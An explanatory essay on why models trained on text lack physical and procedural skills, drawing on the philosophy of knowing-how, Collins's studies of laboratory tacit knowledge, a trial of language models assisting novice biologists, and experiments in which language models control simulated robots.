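# Physical and Procedural Skills Missing from Models Trained on Text

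## Knowing about a task and being able to do it

Large language models learn mostly from text, including a great deal about practical tasks such as folding shirts, returning serves, culturing cells and riding bicycles. That knowledge alone does not enable a system to do these things. Philosophers have debated the difference between *knowing-that* and *knowing-how* since at least the 1940s, and roboticists encounter this difference whenever they connect a language model to a robot body. It also matters for an argument in the theory of AI that a system that pursues one goal capably could pursue almost any other goal just as capably.

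A system's *world model* is what it has learned about how things are and what actions lead to, regardless of the goal it uses that knowledge for. A language model's world model is largely *text-derived*, though the leading systems now also learn from images and video. A *procedural skill* is the ability to carry out a task rather than state facts about it.

A text can describe the parts of a bicycle, the order of the steps in riding it, and the physics of staying upright. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v stays up if it follows a curve of radius r = v² / (g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres; at half the speed it is about 7. Anyone with school mathematics can learn this in five minutes. But to ride, a person must feel the lean before it grows and turn the handlebars by the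 right small amount at the right moment, for that particular bicycle and with their own arms. Many six-year-olds can do this without knowing the formula, and knowing it will not keep a physicist who has never ridden from falling off.

### Ryle's distinction and the reply to it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this difference its modern form in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his 1945 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. He argued against the idea that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers some truth and then applies it. His best-known objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that this idea leads to an infinite regress. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If people had to consider a truth intelligently before every intelligent action, they would have to consider another truth before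 that one, and so on, and nobody could ever begin.

Ryle made a related argument about logic, adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought that more truths of this sort would not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference.

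The regress turned out to be the weaker part of Ryle's case. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on the knowledge that this will open the door without formulating that proposition. If people can use a fact without first contemplating it, the regress never begins. Ryle's other observations are harder to refute. He wrote that telling a stupid player any set of truths would not make him a clever one. He also wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," and that people acquire a skill gradually but learn a fact more or less at once.

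Ryle's view was the orthodoxy for decades. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, then argued that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. They started from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where it is, and the same goes for knowing who, when and why. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical form, so they argued that it should also mean that Mary knows a fact, one that answers the question of how she could play it. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis of "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". It means that there is some way *w* such that Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and that she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

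Stanley and Williamson's position depends on the requirement that a person know the relevant fact in a "practical mode." Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it. She now knows, of a way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, but she still can't swim. Defenders of the position answer that she knows the right fact in the wrong guise, as a spectator. John Koethe and others have objected that the "practical mode" reintroduces knowing-how under another name, and the objection has some force as long as nobody can say what the mode consists of.

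Carlotta Pavese has made the most concrete attempt to explain what it means to represent a task practically, by comparison with computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. On this account, a person represents swimming practically when her representation breaks it into parts she can already perform. The idea applies to robots with little adjustment. A robot can use the instruction "Fold the left sleeve across the back" only if it has an operation for folding sleeves.

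Hearsay, which includes text, raises a related puzzle. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who believes him, John then knows it too. But if Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John still cannot swim. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view reply that telling also fails to transfer much ordinary factual knowledge. Somebody who saw a murder knows about it in a way that somebody who heard about it from the prosecutor does not. Some languages also separate two senses of "know how" that English blurs. A Russian speaker can say without apparent contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (*znaet kak*) but does not know how to play it (*ne umeyet*).

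Nobody in this literature thinks that learning a true description of a task, purely as a description, is enough to be able to do it. For machines, this agreement matters more than the dispute between the two camps, which is over whether people who can do the task have a different kind of knowledge or the same knowledge in a different format. The dispute still has some practical relevance, since a problem of format would probably be easier to fix.

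### Practice without memory, and memory without practice

For a long time, evidence from brain injury seemed to prove Ryle right. A patient known as H.M. could form no new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to relieve his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star with a pencil while he watched the star and his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Psychologists took this as a sign of two memory systems, a *declarative* one for facts and a *procedural* one for skills, and many concluded that a motor skill does not depend on knowing facts.

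Stanley, writing with the neuroscientist Krakauer, disputes this conclusion in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he sat down to the task, and argue that he could not have started without them. Shumita Roy and Norman Park's work with other amnesic patients is consistent with this. They introduced tools whose function nobody could guess from their shape. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to day, but only when somebody explained again each day what the tool was and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer argue that such patients improve in *motor acuity*, meaning that their movements become smoother and vary less. A tennis player needs motor acuity, but she also needs to know what a backhand is and when her opponent's position calls for a drop shot instead of a groundstroke, which is knowledge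 of facts.

H.M.'s result has become harder to explain. *Implicit learning* is the unconscious process by which people adjust their movements, and *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) cites evidence that it hinders people in mirror-reversed tasks even after a few days of practice. In the study's own experiment, the process slowly became less of a hindrance with training, though participants differed widely. It is therefore still unclear how H.M. managed without conscious memory, and one patient's result is not enough to support a general theory of skill.

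Despite this dispute, the distinction between choosing an action and executing it precisely still holds, and it is useful for thinking about machines. Someone can explain in a minute which action to choose, but H.M. became precise only by doing the task. A language model is in roughly the opposite position to his, because it retains all the instructions but has had no practice.

Hubert Dreyfus would have thought even the instructions were of limited use. He compared rules to the training wheels on a bicycle, which learners may need but skilled riders no longer use. If Dreyfus is right, a complete manual describes how beginners perform. Stanley and Krakauer reply that skilled athletes and musicians keep using knowledge to direct the components that practice has made automatic. Their example is a high jumper who tries a new technique, the Fosbury flop, where new knowledge starts the process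 of practice again.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name *tacit knowledge* to what a skilled person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up in the remark that people know more than they can tell. The bicycle was one of his examples: riders keep their balance in conformity with a rule relating speed, lean and curve, few of them know the rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. (The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into kinds, according to why nobody has written it down.)

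The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the corresponding pattern in machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that getting a computer to perform like an adult at draughts or on intelligence tests was comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was very hard. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract reasoning, so people find the older abilities effortless and mistake them for simple ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, similarly remarks in passing that people readily underestimate the complexity of motor control because it comes naturally to them. Moravec's observation, now called *Moravec's paradox*, generalises from the computers of the 1980s. It gives a reason to expect machines to have difficulty with movement, but doesn't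 imply that the difficulty is permanent.

### How robots acquire skills

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. A programmer can write the rule by hand, or a neural network can learn it. For a robot riding a bicycle, the policy would take in lean, speed and steering angle many times a second and output how far to turn the handlebars each time.

In *imitation learning*, a network learns its policy from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of somebody doing the task properly. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a typical procedure called behavioural cloning. The network receives the robot's state and camera images from one moment in a demonstration and predicts the next action, such as a set of joint angles. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the recorded action.

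Many of these recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a shirt or pouring water. The data closely match what the robot can do, because the robot itself made the movements. They are also expensive to collect. Every hour of recording occupies a robot and a person, the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

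*Reinforcement learning* can work without demonstrations. The system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. It may need an enormous number of attempts, so engineers often run it in simulation, where a robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Because the model builds on what it learned before, it usually needs far fewer examples than a model that starts from nothing.

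A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that maps camera images and an instruction in words to robot movements. Developers commonly take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations. This is the most direct current attempt to use knowledge from text to control a robot.

A policy's *embodiment* is the body it controls, including its joints, sensors and hands. A system attempts a task *zero-shot* when it has had no training examples of that task.

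Robots and language models differ most in their supply of training data. Potter reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024. One passage of text also yields many training examples, since a model can learn to predict what comes next from any point in it. Robotics has no comparable stock. People had already written the text for their own reasons before anyone trained models on it, but they had not recorded their joint angles while doing chores such as laundry.

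### One planner, any goal

This matters to the theory of AI because of an argument about how agents fit together. The argument assumes that an agent consists of a world model, which predicts what would happen under a given policy; a search procedure, which looks through possible policies; and an objective U, which scores the predicted outcomes. The agent picks the policy π with the highest expected score, E[U | π]. If U is replaced with another objective V, the world model remains as accurate and the search as thorough as before, so the agent should pursue V as competently as it pursued U.

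This picture underlies the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom formulated in the paper just mentioned. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. This is a claim about logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. He also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully competent in every domain, so such an agent might be unable to ride a bicycle.

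Stuart Armstrong gives a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to be workable, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He notes that this is trivially true for an agent built around an explicit objective, since the designer can substitute another. Neural networks and human beings have no objective that one can separate and replace like this, so he adds another argument. He imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, attached to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves G, so the two together form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who rejects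 orthogonality has to say that nobody could build such an oracle or a general-purpose planner.

The oracle argument is persuasive about decisions, but it assumes that the AI can carry out whichever action it picks. Armstrong explicitly sets physical execution aside in his definition of human-level AI. To avoid worrying about robot bodies, he suggests limiting the list of tasks to those that somebody could do over the internet. That simplification is sensible for an argument about motives, but it leaves out physical skills like those in the shirt and tennis serve examples.

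Readers have interpreted these claims differently. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that few pairings of intelligence and motive are impossible from the much bolder claim that all pairings are about equally likely. Missing skills don't bear directly on either claim, but they do affect how hard a pairing is to produce.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version does make a claim about difficulty. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to found, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient: "the agent is as tractable as the goal". In the article's example, aliens offer to pay a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip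 that humans make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. How many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce the most, are questions of fact, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them at least as well as people who wanted the money. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, but the strong form claims only that wanting something adds no difficulty beyond that of getting it.

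The objection from missing skills is that changing an agent's objective leaves its world model unchanged, which is good enough only if the model already contains what the new goal requires. A world model learned from text might contain everything an agent needs to draft a contract but lack what it needs to stay on a bicycle. If the objective changes from drafting to cycling, the search for a policy either cannot express one that works or cannot distinguish it from the thousands that end in a fall. The agent then needs *goal-specific training*, which is data or practice beyond the training that all its goals share.

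Beren Millidge raises a general form of this worry in *Orthogonality is expensive*. He argues that full generality takes prohibitive resources, while a specialised system can learn a recurring pattern once and reuse it many times. Real architectures therefore balance generality against specialisation to different degrees, and complete orthogonality is one extreme. The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* goes further and claims to refute the thesis, arguing that intelligence is inseparable from embodiment. Its example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI's performance depends on the choice of an underlying abstract machine, which acts as a kind of body, and changing the machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. That looks like a good reason to distrust talk of intelligence in the abstract, but it doesn't seem to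 refute the thesis. If some choice of body makes the agent do well at a goal, then a capable agent with that goal can exist, which is all that Bostrom and Armstrong claim.

Yudkowsky's strong form can also be defended. It allows for any difficulty in the goal itself, and learning to ride is part of the difficulty of riding. Someone who rode for the aliens' money would have to practise as much as someone who rode for love. The article also says that the thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs, and that a particular architecture may suit some goals and not others. A language model is one such architecture. A good planner that lacked a skill could also add a step to its plan to make up for it, such as collecting demonstrations, training a policy, or paying someone who can already ride.

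So no number of clumsy robots could refute the thesis as its proponents state it. But they can cast doubt on a conclusion that is easy to draw from it, that a system with great ability at some things is already about as able at everything else and needs only a new goal. How much doubt they cast depends on how much training is *shared*, done once for all tasks, and how much is *marginal*, added for each new task. If a new skill takes an afternoon of demonstrations, the planner is nearly as general as the argument supposes. If it takes years of data collection, the planner can adopt almost any goal but make progress on comparatively few.

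### Absent, unusable or too slow

A chatbot's failure to fold a shirt reveals nothing about what it has learned, because it has no body. Similarly, several of Ryle's critics have pointed out that a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. A failure is more informative when the system can use a robot, a computer screen or a cooperative person and still fails. Such failures have three main possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

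The information may be *absent* from text. Nobody has written down how a particular worn brake lever feels just before it grips, because nobody had a reason to or nobody could find the words. More reading, longer thought or a slower task won't help a system that lacks this information. It needs measurements, demonstrations or practice of its own.

Alternatively, the information may be present in a form that cannot steer movement. The formula for the curve is correct and complete, but it doesn't help a rider who can't turn it into a pull on the handlebars. The beginner at the swimming pool has the same problem. If this is the obstacle, translating the information into movement should remove it. For instance, a language model could call ready-made movements by name from a library, or a modest amount of fine-tuning could tie words to motions. Unusually fast learning from a few examples would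 suggest that much of the knowledge was already present.

The third possibility is that the system is *too slow*. If a model needs two seconds to work out the right correction, the bicycle will have fallen by the time it responds. The test is to slow the task down, or pause the environment between moves, and see whether the failure goes away.

Each of the following cases, from the laboratory bench to the desktop computer, needs to be checked against all three. More than one may apply at once, and the evidence will not always distinguish them. For example, training on demonstrations supplies new information and a new format together, so a robot's later success does not show which of the two it lacked. Giving the same model more time, or a better set of movements to call on, while changing nothing else can provide much clearer evidence of the cause.

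## Laboratory craft learned from papers and from chatbots

Scientists write up their methods so that others can repeat them, and those who try usually have good equipment and years of training. If they still fail, either the write-up left something out or they could not use what it contained. Laboratories are therefore a good place to see how much a capable person can learn from written instructions.

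### The laser nobody built from the literature

In 1970 Harry Collins, then a sociology student at the University of Essex, was wandering around its laboratories looking for a master's thesis subject. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he settled on a research group that was trying to replicate a new type of gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it earlier that year. Other gas lasers had not worked at pressures above about half an atmosphere, because the electric current tended to jump through the denser gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form.

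The TEA laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built one of the simpler versions could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to build one. By the summer of 1971 he had found two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built or were building one. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

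Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. *New Scientist* published a note about the laser in January 1970, the first journal article followed in June, and about thirteen papers citing it appeared every quarter after that. Preprints and internal reports also circulated.

Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins mapped twelve such links, and in four of them somebody had moved for a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. One visit was often not enough, and groups went home, failed, and then telephoned or went back. Everyone who gave useful help had built a laser themselves. Scientists told Collins about two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars"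 but had never built one, and both failed. A chatbot that has read the whole literature is in the same position, because it has the particulars but has never built a laser.

Laboratories withheld some of the missing information on purpose. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." University groups that competed for grants would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. Authors could have solved this part of the problem by being more candid.

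Other information was missing because the experts did not know that it mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant, and a visiting Canadian noticed this only because of his previous experience. In another case, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

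The study covers a few laboratories in a field so new that experts held contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Collins chose the case partly because it suited his argument, and he did not claim that building the laser from text was impossible. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, its members first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

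### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A later case makes it easier to separate secrecy from skill. The *quality factor*, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and for about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow University team's attempts to match the Moscow results.

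Members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team then tried 20 different ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left with them, but the crystal turned out to be poor. He came back in June 1999 with a better one, and after another week, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

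The experimenters hung the crystal in a loop of thread and had to stop its vibrations from leaking into the thread. A book by the Moscow group had already stated that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but there were no words to describe the right amount. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist said he could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left behind. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose, and the team found by trial and error that only some people's skin worked.

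Some of what the Glasgow team learned was easier to put into words. Checkhov used a much shorter thread than they did, and saved time by doing his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum. He could have written either fact in a letter if he had realised they needed it. The team's leader said that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience." They had been accepting a reading after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov went on making tiny adjustments for days.

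Collins proposed that experimenters should show how hard a result was to get by publishing how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many attempts a new sample still takes. Readers would not learn from this how to grease a thread, but they would know not to give up after a morning. Text can thus help people acquire a skill that it does not contain. Experimenters can also manage without the expert, since an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently in July 1999.

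### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided what Polanyi had called tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if somebody made the effort. They stay unspoken because of secrecy, lack of space, or ignorance of what the other person needs to hear.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge consists of things that people's bodies can do but that they cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
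- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. The rules of language are an example, and so are the conventions that let a cyclist ride safely in traffic.

More text could in principle supply all relational tacit knowledge. That includes the length of Checkhov's thread and, once somebody had noticed it, the transformer's inductance. A model trained on laboratory notebooks, failed attempts and messages between colleagues would learn a good deal that journal articles leave out.

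Somatic knowledge is harder to supply, and whether text can transmit it depends partly on the reader's body. The formula for balancing a bicycle doesn't help a human rider, but a machine that could calculate and move quickly enough might be able to use it.

Collins thinks that people acquire collective knowledge by taking part in a society. His example of language is now a difficult case for this view, because language models have learned to write acceptable sentences from text without taking part in anything, at least in the ordinary sense. Text may carry more collective knowledge than he supposed, particularly about activities that people conduct in writing, but that doesn't help much with physical skills such as greasing a thread.

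### A trial with 153 novices

Collins observed what scientists did. The research nonprofit Active Site ran an experiment to test whether language models help novices do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All of them had four hours of training in how to use language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a set of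 goals, but no protocols and no teacher. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. It was success at all three "core" tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from a genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus (a relatively safe one that cannot replicate by itself). Four of the 77 people with language models managed this, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 without, or 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

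| Task | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The trial had only nine complete successes, too few to measure the effect on the main outcome precisely. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of around 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

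The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In cell culture, they succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The models probably gave modest help, and an enormous effect is unlikely. The experts and practised forecasters whom the team surveyed beforehand had expected a larger benefit than the study found, with completion rising from 12% to 27%.

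The cell culture result is also some evidence against the view that laboratory craft has to pass from person to person. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep a culture sterile and judge the health of cells by eye, so the researchers expected novices to struggle. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded without a mentor or a chatbot. They did have videos, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how something should look, as Checkhov did in person, but Checkhov could also look at the learner's work and point out what was wrong with it.

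### Bad advice and unpractised hands

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that it is at best half right to say the models supplied the knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and focused on the cloning task.

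Before doing any bench work in that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them, which is desk work that a language model ought to be good at. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the language-model group used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 reached the bench with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, and because only 12 of them went on to succeed, the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces.

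The 12 successes were therefore about 41% of the 29 people with a workable plan, rather than 21% of a larger group. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with a correct plan. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Among people who at least requested materials, roughly two thirds of the failures involved a wrong plan. The remaining third must have had some other cause, and lack of manual skill is an obvious candidate.

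Wrong advice is a more ordinary problem than missing tacit knowledge, and better models can fix it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. The team expects that a new trial might show a larger benefit.

### What a written test leaves to the reader

Before the trial, AI models had done very well on written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and had a researcher working on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3.

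In a troubleshooting test, an expert has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms, and the model has to name the cause or the remedy. This measures whether the knowledge is available to somebody who asks well. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem, pick out the relevant details and describe them properly, then judge whether the answer is sensible and carry it out. According to METR, a trial measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people can use it.

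The trial offers some evidence that part of the trouble lay in how people used the models. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask about something one cannot describe. But Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture, so using the models more was not enough on its own.

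Outside biology, too, how well instructions work depends on who reads them. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), language models wrote requests for human help on behalf of a stuck robot. Experts who acted on the requests succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%, although both groups read the same words. A gap between experts and novices also appeared when people wrote the requests.

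Models do help novices a great deal with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that the benefit may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The digital and laboratory studies used different tasks and measures, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction fits the rest of the evidence.

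Newer written tests come closer to laboratory conditions and are harder for models. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an older set of biology questions with more realistic ones, some of which required models to find the relevant documents themselves, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy figures scientists select for publication may hide the ambiguity of everyday results.

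Some of the remaining difficulty is unrelated to manual skill. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) lets models design experiments on simulated copies of real laboratories, where no pipetting is necessary, and the best model averages less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A 2025 study of AI agents operating an atomic-force microscope, summarised in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), found that good scores on questions about the field did not reliably predict laboratory competence. A model that does well on a written test but is less useful in the laboratory may therefore lack experimental judgement rather than dexterity.

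### How far instruction replaces practice

The trial can reasonably be criticized for being short, using models that are now old, and testing people who had never done the work. People with models were further along at most steps when the eight weeks ended, so some of them might have finished with more time. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to think current models would do better. Experts can also spot bad answers that a beginner would follow. METR adds that trials may underestimate what models can do in the world, because people take time to learn to use them and other developers later build helpful tools around them.

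Settling the first two objections requires another trial. Active Site intends to repeat the study, and METR's researcher has called for one about every six months, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. The third objection is weaker here than it would be in a debate about biological risk. Experts have already practised, so a trial with them could show that models give good advice, but testing whether advice can replace practice calls for novices.

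Even so, everyone in the trial had up to 156 hours in the laboratory and unlimited attempts, and the groups differed only in where their instructions came from. The results show that better instruction can make practice more efficient, as it seems to have done in cell culture, but not that anyone can skip the practice. The Glasgow team that Collins studied also had to keep trying, even after a week beside an expert.

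All these learners had been handling small objects and judging by eye since childhood, and an instruction such as "wipe off most of the grease" relies on those abilities without mentioning them. In the terms of the argument about planners and goals, these abilities are shared training that people already have, so a new laboratory skill requires only the additional training specific to it. That took days for many of the novices' cell cultures and more than the eight weeks available for most of their DNA assemblies. A planner that works through people doesn't have to supply the shared training, as long as its instructions are correct and the people have time to practise.

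## Language models in direct control of robot bodies

Unlike the novices in the biology trial, a language model connected to a robot has never practised with the body it controls. Any skill it shows must come from its general training, from what it works out during the task, or from software between it and the motors.

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared these sources of skill. They connected twelve general-purpose models from five developers to simulated bodies. The simplest were toy systems, such as a pendulum that the model had to keep upright. The others were a robot arm fixed in place, a four-legged robot called the Go2, and a humanoid called the G1, which has 29 joints. The team also did some runs on a real Go2, the robot from Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch.

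### Four ways to connect a model to a body

In *direct control*, the model chooses every low-level command itself. With a legged robot, it sets the forces at the joints, receives feedback on the result, and sets them again. With the arm, it sends seven numbers that control how the gripper moves.

The model can instead write a controller, a Python program that takes in sensor readings and returns commands. Once written, the program runs at full speed without the model. The model can also train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, designing the reward, the network and the training schedule.

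Finally, the model can supervise a policy that someone else trained. On the Go2, the model sets a speed and direction, and the policy computes how to move the legs. On the arm, a VLA called MolmoAct proposes each movement, and the model accepts, edits or replaces it.

Speed is an obstacle to direct control of a legged robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that such control requires a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

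If a robot balances with its weight at height h above its feet, a small lean grows between corrections by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds. For a height of 70 centimetres, that is every 0.27 seconds. In 12 milliseconds the lean grows by less than 5%, which a controller can easily correct. In 2.5 seconds it grows more than ten-thousandfold, so even a lean of a hundredth of a degree is enough to make the robot fall.

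Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model generated its next command to a toy or a legged robot. One simulated second of direct control took 83 calls to the model, or roughly three and a half to seven minutes, but the robot could not fall during the pauses. The pauses were meant to show what the models could do if they were faster, and they also separate slowness from other causes of failure. The team did not pause the simulator for the arm, which can stay where it is while the model generates a command.

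### Results by body and connection

Each model made 200 attempts to control the arm directly, five at each of 40 kitchen tasks adapted from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. The model received images and the gripper's force-sensor readings, but not the coordinates of any object. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. Partial progress was much more common, and newer models were more likely than older ones to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it before failing.

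Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged Go2 robot balanced by commanding its joints directly, but could not get it to stand up. Models did better when they wrote programs to control the robot. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote controllers that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show that it was stable. But these successes depended on favourable conditions. When some starting positions had the robot on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

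No model stood the humanoid up from a collapsed position in any trial, although newer models were better at balancing it once it was upright. Slowness can't explain this failure, because the simulator paused for the models, and their programs ran at full speed.

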